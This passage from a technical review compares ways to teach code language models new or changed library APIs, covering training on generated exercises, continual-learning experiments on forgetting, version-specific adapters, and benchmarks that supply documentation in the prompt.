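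Larger models learned more from the same exercises. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 48.1 per cent on LEANN with 14 billion weights and 58.8 per cent with 32 billion. On reaction, the scores were 27.3 and 33.8 per cent. Most programs for the C++ libraries still failed. Only 29.3 per cent of the best model's programs for sqlgen compiled, although about three-quarters of those also passed their tests.

When the researchers left out one part of the method at a time, the scores of the 14-billion-weight model changed as follows (pass@1, per cent).

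| Version | sqlgen | reaction | Hexi | LEANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full UCD-Training | 22.2 | 29.1 | 47.2 | 55.2 |
| Without exercises on single relations | 21.3 | 19.8 | 44.2 | 54.6 |
| Without exercises on several functions | 9.8 | 24.2 | 30.8 | 25.5 |
| Without tasks made from the tests | 21.7 | 21.6 | 46.1 | 49.8 |
| Without the check of questions and reference answers | 15.2 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 39.1 |

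Leaving out the multi-function exercises more than halved the scores on sqlgen and LEANN. Part of this drop was probably due to having less training data. In a separate test on LEANN, the score rose from 25.5 per cent with none of these exercises to 40.6 per cent with 2,000, 48.1 per cent with 4,000 and 55.2 per cent with about 6,000. The complete set for LEANN has about 6,000 exercises of all kinds, so the multi-function ones must make up most of it, and leaving them out removed most of the training data. On reaction, by contrast, the exercises on single relations mattered most, even though they are much simpler.

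Checking the questions and answers added 16.1 points on LEANN and 7.0 on sqlgen, but only about 2 on Hexi and reaction. Ou and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and complexity of the code. Size alone can't explain it, since LEANN has only about 1,400 more lines than Hexi, but functions in LEANN and sqlgen depend on an average of five or six other pieces of code, compared with two in Hexi and four in reaction. Even though DeepSeek was given all the relevant source code, it made enough mistakes to make the training less effective when they weren't removed.

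### Gaps in the UCD-Training comparison

The retrieval baseline was a weak one. For each task, it searched the library for similar snippets of code and added them to the prompt, and the model then wrote its program in one attempt. Unlike a coding agent, the model could not look up types and functions in other files, or compile its program and correct the errors. With retrieval, only 11.2 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs compiled for sqlgen and 11.6 per cent for reaction. The trained models also had only one attempt, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but it does not show that training beats an agent with access to the repository.

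The way Ou and colleagues made their exercises also suggests that the search was at fault. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus averaged only 13.3 per cent on the benchmark with ordinary retrieval. But when UCD-Training gave the same model the exact source code it needed, the model wrote the exercises and solved the programming tasks made from the tests. Those tasks may have been easier than the benchmark, and UCD-Training discarded the failures. Even so, the wrong code in the model's prompt probably lowered its benchmark score.

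It is also unclear whether the continued pretraining was necessary. Separating its effect from that of the exercises would take four versions of the model: one with neither, one with each alone and one with both. Ou and colleagues report results for the version with both and the version with pretraining alone, which averaged 8.9 per cent. They varied the number of passes over the source code from one to three, but did not test a model trained with the exercises and no passes over the source code.

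The reported runs give some reason to doubt the benefit. A second pass lowered the score on LEANN from 55.2 to 46.4 per cent, and a third pass gave 47.6. On sqlgen, the score fell from 22.2 to 21.3 and then to 18.3 per cent. One pass could still be better than none, since the first pass over a text may teach the model something that further passes add little to. But PriCoder produced large gains on its two libraries without continued pretraining. The exercises clearly produced most of the measurable improvement in UCD-Training, and the effect of the source code could be anything from useful to slightly harmful.

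The published scores for sqlgen and LEANN are the best the researchers obtained across different numbers of passes, measured on the same tasks they used for the final comparison, which would tend to inflate the method's results slightly. The researchers also don't report checking whether the exercises resemble the benchmark tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did. The two sets could be similar because both combine the same library's public functions.

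### Libraries without tests or with wrong documentation

Both methods rely on a reasonably well-kept library. UCD-Training takes two of its three kinds of exercises from the maintainers' tests. For a library without tests, it could produce only the exercises on single relations, and Ou and colleagues did not evaluate training on those alone. The model trained without multi-function exercises still had the tasks made from the tests, so its 25.5 per cent on LEANN probably overestimates how well a model would do on a library without tests. A team could have a model write new tests, but would still need another way to find out which functions belong together.

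PriCoder needs documentation, because its first examples come from there, and a function that the documentation omits would enter an example only by accident. It doesn't need existing tests, because the model writes its own, but it does need to run the library. That is easy for ndonnx but may be hard for an internal billing system that needs a live database. Zhang and colleagues note that company libraries are often tied to special environments, which is one reason they tested on public ones.

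How wrong documentation would affect PriCoder depends on the mistake. Suppose the manual for gauge 2.0 still called the parameter `sep`. Every example that followed the manual would crash, and the filter would reject it. The model would not learn the wrong name from the examples, but it would learn the right one only if it happened to guess `delimiter`. The training data would therefore probably lack examples of the parameter that the manual gets wrong.

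A mistake that causes no crash is more dangerous. If the manual gave the wrong default separator, an example that relied on the default would still run and return badly split columns. A test would catch this if it checked the values, but not if it checked only whether the function returned something. The third filter would help little, because the model that judges the example has no better source for the default than the manual. UCD-Training is less prone to such errors because its exercises come from the source code, which defines the default. But it checks names, argument counts and agreement between answers in its multi-function exercises without running the code, so a misreading of what a function does could pass all of these checks.

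Neither group tested its method with faulty documentation or missing tests. Both used small, actively maintained public libraries, and Zhang and colleagues chose theirs partly because the documentation was usable. An old internal library with an outdated manual and few tests would be harder for both methods, but a company may most want a model's help with that kind of library.

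## Experiments that update a model release after release

PriCoder and UCD-Training each train a model on a single version of a library. Repeating the training for each new release changes weights that earlier rounds had set. The model may then get worse at unrelated work, such as sorting a list or querying a database. It may also stop writing correct code for gauge 1.0, which some users still run.

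Researchers use the word forgetting for both, but a remedy for one may not affect the other, or may make it worse. Replaying general code protects general skill but doesn't help the model retain `sep`. Replaying old gauge programs keeps `sep` available, but unless those programs state their version, it also makes the model more likely to use `sep` in code for version 2, as in the frequency model described earlier.

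### A stream of unseen Java APIs

An early experiment on repeated training used small models and simulated the arrival of new APIs. In *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues chose 50 Java classes and interfaces from five domains, then pretrained two models from scratch on more than nine million Java functions that used none of these classes or interfaces. One model had 110 million weights and resembled GPT-2. The other had 125 million and resembled RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the five domains in turn: general utilities, security, Android, web programming and Google's Guava library.

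The researchers tested whether the model predicted a call exactly as the programmer had written it. They measured forgetting for a domain as the score just after training on it minus the score after training on the last domain. The GPT-2-like model predicted the right function in 49.9 per cent of the general-utility cases before any fine-tuning, 57.4 per cent just after training on that domain and 51.7 per cent at the end, so four later rounds undid three-quarters of the gain. For security, the score rose from 53.7 to 60.9 per cent and then fell to 54.2 per cent, which erased almost all of the gain. The RoBERTa-like model forgot more, probably because the researchers had to give it a new, untrained output layer.

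Weyssow and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with five continual-learning methods. Their replay method keeps 200 examples from earlier domains and mixes them into each new round, while cumulative training keeps all the earlier examples. The other three methods store no examples. They add a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered before. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the training loss is

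$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value after the previous round, $F_i$ estimates how much the earlier performance depends on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. SI and RWalk work similarly but build up their estimates of importance during training.

The table shows how many percentage points the GPT-2-like model lost when it had to write the whole call, including the parameters. A negative number means the score rose. The last column gives the final score on Guava, the newest domain.

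| Method | General | Security | Android | Web | Guava score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.0 | 13.6 | 10.7 | 5.1 | 44.9 |
| EWC | 13.0 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 45.7 |
| SI | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 43.1 |
| RWalk | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 41.2 |
| Replay, 200 examples | 11.1 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 43.7 |
| Cumulative training | 2.0 | −13.3 | −2.3 | −4.6 | 31.4 |

Cumulative training nearly eliminated forgetting but left the model 13.5 points worse on Guava than plain fine-tuning did. Low forgetting can therefore come partly from having learned little. Replay helped only modestly on whole calls, but it stored only 200 examples, while even the smallest domain had 13,448 training examples. It helped more on the easier task of naming the function, where it cut the loss on security from 6.7 to 3.0 points.

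These domains do not conflict, since learning Guava does not make a security call obsolete. The experiment therefore shows how easily a small model forgets one library while learning another, but it does not test learning a new version of the same library. Its exact-match scoring also counts other calls as wrong even when they would have worked.

### A decade of web crawls, tested on library manuals

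*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) increases the number of updates from five to 113. The researchers divided Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 snapshots dated from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it on each later one. The longest runs used 440 billion tokens in total, including about 2.9 billion per update.

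Their tests included the official documentation of 16 NumPy releases, from 1.13.0 in 2017 to 2.1.0 in 2024, and 11 PyTorch releases, from 1.8.0 in 2021 to 2.4.0 in 2024. They rebuilt the documentation for each release from the library's code repository as it stood at the time. The models were trained on ordinary web pages, so the tests measure how general updates affected a model's knowledge of the two libraries, not how training on the documentation would affect it.

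The measure was perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average next-token loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. Some manuals are harder to predict than others, so Li and colleagues subtracted the loss of a reference model that they had trained from scratch on data from the whole period:

$$R_{i,j} = L_{i,j} - L_j^{*}$$

Here $L_{i,j}$ is the loss on manual $j$ after update $i$, and $L_j^{*}$ is the reference model's loss on the same manual. A value of 0.1 means a perplexity about 10.5 per cent higher than the reference model's.

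Repeated training also requires choosing a learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In ordinary pretraining, the rate climbs to a peak and then falls along a cosine curve until the end. The simplest schedule for updates repeats this curve every month with the same peak, and another lowers the peak from month to month. The best fixed peak was $10^{-4}$, a thirtieth of the peak in the initial training. With a peak of $10^{-3}$, the model did worse on both old and new web pages, while peaks below $10^{-4}$ reduced forgetting but made the model worse on new pages.

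The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an established recipe that raises the learning rate again for each new body of text and replays a little of the original data. Some earlier work recommended raising the rate to about its original peak. Li and colleagues suspect that they needed a lower peak because their updates were smaller and more frequent. Updates for library releases would also be smaller and more frequent.

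For replay, they reserved a share of each month's tokens for the newest snapshot and divided the rest equally among the older ones. One version reserved half for the newest snapshot, and another gave every snapshot an equal share, which leaves only 1 per cent for the newest by the hundredth month. The next table gives the average difference from the reference model (lower is better) on manuals older than the model's latest data and on those closest in date to that data.

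| Training | NumPy, older | NumPy, current | PyTorch, older | PyTorch, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same peak each month, no replay | 0.054 | 0.070 | −0.020 | −0.002 |
| Falling peak, no replay | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 0.027 |
| Same peak, half replay | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Same peak, equal share for every snapshot | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.106 | 0.119 |
| Falling peak, half replay | 0.036 | 0.039 | 0.058 | 0.070 |
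| Retraining from scratch every two years | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.057 |

Replay helped with NumPy and hurt with PyTorch, including in shorter runs that varied the amount of replay. In those runs, when the newest snapshot's share of the training data fell from 90 to 10 per cent, the figure for older NumPy manuals improved from 0.069 to 0.042, while the figure for older PyTorch manuals worsened from 0.066 to 0.163. Li and colleagues recommend a share of about half as a compromise.

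Their explanation is that NumPy is an old library and is most prominent in the early snapshots, whereas PyTorch appeared only in 2016. Replaying pages from 2013 therefore leaves fewer tokens for pages that could mention PyTorch. If that is right, when people wrote about a library matters more than how fast its functions change, and the replay in this study was mostly unrelated old web text. The result doesn't show that replaying PyTorch 1.8 programs would harm a model's knowledge of PyTorch 2.4.

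The alternative was to train a new model from scratch about every two years. The seven models in that series used 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the longest runs of updates. On general web pages, updating with a falling peak and half replay matched the retrained series on older pages and did better on current ones. On NumPy, retraining was clearly better than every updating method. On PyTorch, the simplest updates did best, partly because a model retrained every two years can be nearly two years out of date.

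These figures don't show whether a model can use both NumPy 1.26 and NumPy 2.0. Much of a manual stays the same between releases, so a model can predict most of an old manual from the new one. As in the earlier gauge example, learning one decisive parameter name barely changes the average loss. Differences as large as those in the table must come from much broader learning, such as familiarity with the manual's subject and style. Li and colleagues used perplexity because they found it hard to design accuracy tests for models of this size whose results could be distinguished from noise.

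### Why a later study found little forgetting

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) makes updating look much safer. The researchers took six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights and trained each on web pages that Common Crawl collected after the model's cutoff. The main training set contained 6 billion tokens of educational pages. The test used true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news.

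Scores on questions about events after the cutoff rose for five of the six models. Scores on questions about earlier events also rose, by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. For the two models the researchers tracked during training, the scores levelled off within the first third, which favours short updates. A separate model, Gemma 3 1B, did no better after seven passes over the data than after one.

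Öncel and colleagues attribute the gains on older events to web crawls revisiting the same pages. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in the snapshots were new to the archive. The rest led to pages it had already collected, so the new text repeated much of the old.

Averages also conceal losses. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, OLMo 2 7B corrected 26.0 per cent of its answers and spoiled 9.3 per cent. Across 191 measurements, the share of answers spoiled, $f$, rose with the share corrected, $a$, approximately as

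$$f = 0.60\,a + 0.025$$

so an update that corrected 20 per cent of the answers would spoil about 14.5 per cent. Some of these changes were probably lucky or unlucky guesses. OLMo 2 7B also gained 16.7 points on the older true-or-false questions but only 2.0 on the older multiple-choice ones, which suggests that part of the improvement was in handling the question format.

The results differ from those of the Java experiment largely because of the data. Weyssow and colleagues removed every example that used functions from more than one domain, so no later round repeated an earlier domain. Their models were also about a tenth the size of the smallest ones in this study, and they trained them five times, whereas Öncel and colleagues updated each model once.

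The TiC-LM snapshots also contained repeated pages, so overlap alone does not explain why its results differ. In that study, models trained without replay still became considerably worse at predicting old web pages. That loss built up over years of monthly updates, and it reflected changes in the format and mix of pages as well as forgotten facts. On Wikipedia facts that had not changed, these models did about as well as models trained with replay. The two studies are therefore compatible, because training on new web data preserves knowledge that the web keeps repeating, and a single update is too short to erase much of the rest.

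A new release's manual has some of this built-in replay, since it describes all the functions that did not change. But it contains no general programming, and it replaces `sep` instead of repeating it. For text this narrow, the developer has to add the old material deliberately. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of replay in their in-cell learning experiments, although they used facts instead of code. After five later updates without replay, a model retained 19.3 per cent of what it had first learned. It retained 84.8 per cent when each update replayed a sample of the earlier material.

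Even with replay, an 8-billion-weight model became worse at learning new facts over one sequence of six updates. Its recall of newly taught facts fell from 76 per cent for the first batch to 38 per cent for the last. Some of that decline is specific to in-cell learning, because each update leaves less room to change the weights. But ordinary training can show a similar trade-off between retaining old material and learning new material. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on English, then French, then German. For a model with 1 billion weights, using replay for half of the data lowered the final loss on English from 3.70 to 2.50 but raised the loss on German, the newest language, from 2.00 to 2.33.

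### Tokens that the new text never uses

Replay requires old data, but most companies do not have their model's original training text. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for where in the model the damage occurs so that they could limit it without that text.

At its last step, a language model turns its internal state $h$ into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each token $t$ has its own list of weights for this, called its output embedding, $w_t$. The score is the product $h^\top w_t$, and the scores determine the probabilities $p_t$. During training, the gradient that adjusts an output embedding is

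$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t = y])\,h$$

where $y$ is the token that actually came next and $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. A token that occurs in the new text is sometimes pushed up and sometimes down. One that never occurs is only ever pushed down. Each push is tiny because $p_t$ is tiny, but the pushes mostly point the same way.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, then enlarges them. Leaving aside a small term that shrinks all weights, it changes a weight by

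$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its typical size and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. Suppose the gradient is always $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Dividing by its own size almost cancels its smallness, and the weight moves by 83 per cent of the full learning rate. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, it moves by only 0.05 per cent.

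Han and colleagues tested this account by freezing different parts of a model while they trained it on Korean text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. In five models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the input embeddings with equally small gradients had almost no effect.

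Their remedy is to raise $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings only. In seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, this removed 39.4 to 67.9 per cent of the forgetting and again did not reduce learning on average. The researchers excluded an eighth model from that range because it broke down at its normal learning rate. The change has to be in place during training, because attempts to repair the embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5 per cent.

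The higher $\epsilon$ can be combined with replay. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1 per cent replay alone removed 27.7 per cent of the forgetting, the higher $\epsilon$ alone removed 69.5 per cent, and both together removed 79.8 per cent.

The main range comes from training on Korean, which shares few tokens with English. Training three of the models on code caused less forgetting. It raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.51 to 0.66 for Korean, and the higher $\epsilon$ removed 53 to 73 per cent of that increase. When the researchers instead fine-tuned models on English instructions, which introduce little new vocabulary, most of the forgetting was in the inner layers, and the higher $\epsilon$ removed only 6 to 15 per cent of it.

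A library's manual and source code would probably resemble the first two cases. Han and colleagues count a token as rare if it occurs fewer than 1,000 times in a training text of 40 million tokens. In a manual of 1.3 million tokens, at most 1,300 different tokens could occur that often, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Absent tokens have less time to drift in a short training run, but each release adds another run. In a test with ten times the usual amount of code, the loss on other text rose by 1.27, and the higher $\epsilon$ removed 56 per cent of that rise. The higher $\epsilon$ ought therefore to help when a model is trained repeatedly on a narrow library corpus, although the experiments did not test this.

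Adapters provide much of this protection by default because they normally don't change the output embeddings. When Han and colleagues trained the output embeddings along with an adapter, forgetting increased 23-fold.

If the new text never contains `sep`, a higher $\epsilon$ should keep that token from becoming less likely everywhere. The model's inner layers can still learn to make `delimiter` more likely than `sep` after `load_readings("june.csv",`, and they must do so for the update to work. A higher $\epsilon$ therefore protects general skill but does not help keep gauge 1.0 usable.

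### Keeping two versions usable

Some update methods discard the old version on purpose. *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Code Comprehension* (2026) divides the history of a code repository into ten periods and updates a model on questions and answers from each. One part of the loss makes the current answer more likely than the outdated one, and another retrains the model on a sample of answers that are still valid. For gauge, this method would make the model more likely to use `delimiter` than `sep` and retrain it on functions that had not changed. This suits a team that always upgrades to the latest version, but not users who stay on gauge 1.0.

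The tests in this line of work also seldom cover an old version. *Temporal Adaptive Fine-Tuning* scores answers to questions. *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (2025) compares ways of following a changing repository and scores whether a model finds the right files. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) does run programs after a series of changes to a model's knowledge of APIs, but it tests the changed functions in their new form, along with functions the changes didn't affect.

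Two of the earlier benchmarks run code in both old and new library versions, but Rasyidi and Faiz tested models without further training, and *Beyond Repository Boundaries* tested retrieval.

In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closest to training a model and testing it by running its code against many library versions. Their benchmark covers 202 versions of 36 Python libraries in 601 combinations, and it runs each program with the stated versions installed. They trained separate LoRA adapters for groups of versions, such as PyTorch before 1.10, and a gate that selects the adapters for each request. Training on a new version need not overwrite what the model learned about an old one, because the adapters have separate weights.

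With Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters raised the number of solved tasks from 49 to 50 out of 335. They also raised the number solved without deprecated functions from 18 to 22 out of 82. When the researchers changed the library versions to combinations absent from training, the score fell from 27 to 25 out of 184 tasks, partly because the gate sometimes chose the wrong adapter. For example, it sent a request about the `datasets` library to an adapter trained on the much older version 1.1.3.

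Wu and colleagues trained for many versions, but not in sequence. The experiments that trained in sequence did not run code for both the old and the new version of a library. A direct test would train a model on gauge 1.0, then 2.0, then 3.0, and after each round ask it for programs in every version so far and run them. The drift matrix that Rasyidi and Faiz used for Qiskit would suit this test. If the score for version 1.0 programs run in version 1.0 fell between rounds, it would show that the model had lost some of its ability to write version 1.0 code, which perplexity does not show.

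For a single library, a tool could avoid the gate's mistakes by reading the installed version from the project and loading the matching adapter. This is harder for programs that use several libraries. Five libraries with three supported versions each have 243 possible combinations. Fifteen adapters, one per version, would cover them only if the adapters worked well together in every combination, and the results on unfamiliar combinations give little reason to expect that.

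## Experiments that compare training with supplying the documentation

A model that reads the manual for the installed version needs no adapters, however many combinations of versions there are. But it has to get the right pages and use them well. UCD-Training outscored larger models that used retrieval, but retrieval probably gave those models the wrong code. Supplying oracle documentation, meaning the pages known to be correct, allows a fairer comparison. Two research groups have tested this with the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and their results seem to contradict each other.

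### Tasks built around one model's gaps

NovelAPIBench, by Liu and colleagues, covers 21 Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy, PyTorch and newer tools for building AI agents. For each library, a program compares the last release before December 2023 with a recent one and lists the functions and classes that are new or have a changed signature. This produced 2,600 candidates.

GPT-5-mini then helped to assemble the documentation and wrote the tasks, which are short Python programs, each with a gap to fill. A task for gauge might supply the name of a semicolon-separated file and require the readings from it, without mentioning `load_readings`. The model's code passes if it runs and calls the intended function in the same way as the reference solution. The check usually compares what the call returned or which arguments it received. It does not examine the program's final output, so the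 scores measure correct use of one function, not whether the whole program is right.

The researchers filter the tasks separately for each model. They first remove any task the model solves without documentation in any of three attempts, then any task that GPT-5-mini cannot solve in three attempts with all the documentation. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the first filter reduced 2,329 tasks to 2,145, and the second left 1,670, covering 856 functions and classes in 20 of the libraries. The model scores near zero without documentation because the first filter removed the tasks it could solve that way. Its scores with documentation are higher than they would be on unselected tasks.

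### Which documentation helps most

The table shows the percentage of the 1,670 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved on its first attempt. In the middle column, the prompt contained material about exactly the right function, while in the last column it contained whatever a search for that material returned.

| Material in the prompt | Supplied directly | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.7 |
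| Description of behaviour | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Name | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Name and signature | 43.0 | 25.6 |
| Signature and description | 46.9 | 34.7 |
| Source code | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| Usage examples | 67.2 | 44.8 |
| Signature and examples | 69.5 | 49.4 |
| Everything | 71.4 | 51.0 |

Two or three short examples helped the model more than any other single kind of material, and brought it close to the score it reached with all the material combined. The model did badly with the description alone, partly because the prompt gave the function's name separately. Only 14 per cent of the programs it wrote from a description alone contained a call to the right function.

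Examples had a large advantage over signatures only for new functions, where examples gave 68.5 per cent and signatures 39.6. For functions whose signature had changed, examples gave 61.2 per cent, signatures 58.8, and both together 71.4. The signature of `load_readings` shows that `sep` has become `delimiter`, but an example such as `load_readings("june.csv")` does not, because it works in both versions of gauge.

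GPT-5-mini had seen the examples when it wrote the tasks, which gave the examples an unfair advantage. In 85 per cent of the tasks, at least one example used the same set of named arguments as the reference solution. When Liu and colleagues generated new examples that had not been used to write the tasks, the score with examples alone fell from 67.8 to 61.0 per cent on the 1,617 tasks they could compare. Signatures gave 44.5 per cent on the same tasks, so examples still helped most overall. But for changed functions, the new examples scored 8 points lower than signatures.

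Larger models used the documentation better. With full documentation, the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder solved 84.2 and 84.8 per cent of their own sets of tasks. The 7-billion-weight version, also with full documentation, solved 86.0 per cent of the easy tasks but only 44.4 per cent of the hard ones, in which the call was part of a longer computation.

Having to search for the documentation lowered the score from 71.4 to 51.0 per cent. The search returned five passages, and for 77 per cent of the tasks at least one of them concerned the right function. On those tasks, the model scored 65.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 when it received the material directly. The corresponding scores on the other tasks were 1.9 and 60.1 per cent. Failed searches therefore account for about two-thirds of the loss, and incomplete or distracting results for the remainder. A better search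 could recover much of this loss, because the study used a small search model that read only the first 512 tokens of each passage. This limit cut off part of most passages when the material included everything.

### Training on other functions

Liu and colleagues ran two training tests to answer different questions. One measured whether practice with unfamiliar functions in general helps a model with a new one. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 1,502 tasks about 722 functions and classes, then tested it on 348 tasks about 178 others.

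Two LoRA adapters were trained, one on tasks and solutions alone and the other with RAFT, a method that adds documentation to the training prompts. Most of the RAFT prompts contained documentation for the right function and two others, but a fifth of them left out the documentation for the right function. This gave the model practice in picking out the relevant part.

Without documentation, the trained models solved 2.3 and 1.7 per cent of the test tasks, which used functions they had not trained on. With full documentation, they solved 82.8 and 85.3 per cent, while the untrained model solved 71.3 per cent. Training on some functions therefore helped the model use documentation about others.

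Part of that improvement probably came from learning what the benchmark rewards. In 24 of the 348 tasks, the untrained model ignored the documented function and wrote equivalent code itself, which always counts as a failure. Each trained model did this only once. The adapter trained without documentation gained almost as much as the RAFT adapter, so most of the improvement did not require practice in reading documentation. But of the 37 failures that lay in the code around the call, one trained model corrected 16 and the other 24, which a preference for library functions would not explain. GPT-5-mini wrote both the training and test tasks, so a test on programs from another source would show how much of the skill carries over.

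### Training on the functions in the test

The other test measured recall. Liu and colleagues took 296 functions and classes that each had an easy, a medium and a hard task. They trained the model on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, repeating this for each level of difficulty. They also trained a control model on the same number of tasks about other functions from the same libraries.

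Training with the usual three passes over the data had almost no effect. Without documentation, the trained model solved 1.9 per cent of the new tasks, and the control solved 1.5 per cent. With ten passes and a learning rate five times as high, the trained model solved 19.5 per cent, and the control solved 1.9 per cent. This model solved 97.4 per cent of the tasks it had trained on. The untrained model solved 65.6 per cent of the new tasks when given the documentation.

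This large gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones resembles the result with a single biography per invented person. Here the model saw each function in only two worked examples, repeated ten times. PriCoder's training set for ndonnx was far more varied. Its 20,000 examples used an average of 3.7 functions each, so each function in the library appeared in about 400 of them. The 19.5 per cent came from training on only two examples per function, so it is weak evidence of how far training can go.

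Both tests used supervised fine-tuning with adapters. Liu and colleagues did not test continued pretraining, which they list among the methods that might give a different balance between recall and use of documentation.

### Why perfect documentation helped less in another test

Zhang and colleagues, who developed PriCoder, drew a more pessimistic conclusion about supplying documentation. They gave models the signature and description of every function a task required. The table shows pass@1 in per cent.

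| Model | ndonnx, without | ndonnx, with | numba-cuda, without | numba-cuda, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.36 | 38.05 | 10.59 | 17.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.37 | 52.60 | 16.04 | 24.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.86 | 30.36 | 8.13 | 13.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 27.22 | 37.87 | 29.95 | 39.04 |

Even DeepSeek-V3, almost a hundred times the size of the others, failed most of the tasks when given the right documentation. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better on numba-cuda, where its score rose from 35.88 to 44.22 per cent.

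Some of the errors were simple. In one ndonnx task, DeepSeek-Coder had to multiply an array by a number. According to the documentation, `multiply` needs at least one ndonnx array, which `asarray` can create, but the model called `multiply` on the raw input. In another task, it called `ndonnx.where` with one argument instead of three. NumPy's `where` accepts a single argument, so the model may have followed NumPy's usage.

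The documentation in this test had no usage examples, which were the most helpful material in NovelAPIBench. With only signatures and descriptions, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 46.9 per cent in NovelAPIBench, compared with 52.60 per cent on ndonnx and 24.97 per cent on numba-cuda.

Zhang and colleagues also tried examples without documentation. For each task, they put the four most similar tasks from PriCoder's training set in the prompt, with their solutions. On numba-cuda, this raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 16.04 to 30.96 per cent, a larger gain than perfect signatures gave. On ndonnx, the model scored 41.89 per cent, less than with perfect signatures. For this model, four examples in the prompt gave about three-quarters of the benefit of training on the whole set. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 38 per cent on ndonnx and 59 per cent on numba-cuda. The researchers did not test examples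 together with perfect signatures, the combination that worked well in NovelAPIBench.

*Learning from Execution* suggests another way to supply information that function signatures omit, such as restrictions on a function's use and the order in which functions work together. Its system writes guidelines from the results of running programs and retrieves them for later tasks, without training the model.

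The tasks also differed in length. A NovelAPIBench task tests one function, while the ndonnx tasks need an average of 4.56 and the numba-cuda tasks 6.73. If every call has to be right and errors are independent, a model that uses each function correctly 87 per cent of the time will complete 53 per cent of tasks with 4.56 functions. At 81 per cent, it will complete about a quarter of tasks with 6.73. Both figures are close to Qwen2.5-Coder's scores with documentation. The calculation is crude, because a program can sometimes pass without using the library, but it shows that a model can score low on long tasks even if it uses each function fairly reliably.

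The task filters widen the difference further. Zhang and colleagues kept tasks that a model could solve without documentation, which left less room for documentation to help, and tasks that a strong model might fail even with it. If NovelAPIBench had kept the tasks that GPT-5-mini could not solve, and Qwen2.5-Coder had failed them all, Qwen2.5-Coder would have scored about 56 per cent with full documentation instead of 71.4 per cent. The tests for ndonnx and numba-cuda also check the program's result, which NovelAPIBench does not.

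These differences are large enough to explain the apparent contradiction. Models of this size can use one well-documented function most of the time, especially with an example to follow, but they often fail when they have to combine several functions by working from their signatures.

Supplying more documentation can lower scores. Adding the source code of the required functions left the ndonnx scores almost unchanged but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score on numba-cuda from 24.97 to 5.08 per cent and Llama's from 13.10 to 5.13. In NovelAPIBench, supplying source code gave better results than supplying signatures alone, but each prompt contained the code for one function, typically about 26 lines. A numba-cuda prompt contained the code for about seven functions. The amount of code may have lowered the numba-cuda scores, although the study does not test this.

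### Training and documentation together

Both groups also combined training with documentation, and their results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B can be set side by side (pass@1, per cent).

| Test | Neither | Documentation only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAPIBench, RAFT on other functions | 0.3 | 71.3 | 1.7 | 85.3 |
| NovelAPIBench, long training on the tested functions | not reported | 65.6 | 19.5 | 74.6 |
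| PriCoder, ndonnx | 23.4 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| PriCoder, numba-cuda | 16.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 | 38.2 |

With the right documentation in the prompt, training added between 4 and 14 points. In NovelAPIBench, the choice of training functions made little difference. With documentation, the control model from the recall test scored 73.1 per cent and the model trained on the tested functions scored 74.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. In that benchmark, training made the model better at using documented functions in general, but the facts about the tested functions came from the documentation.

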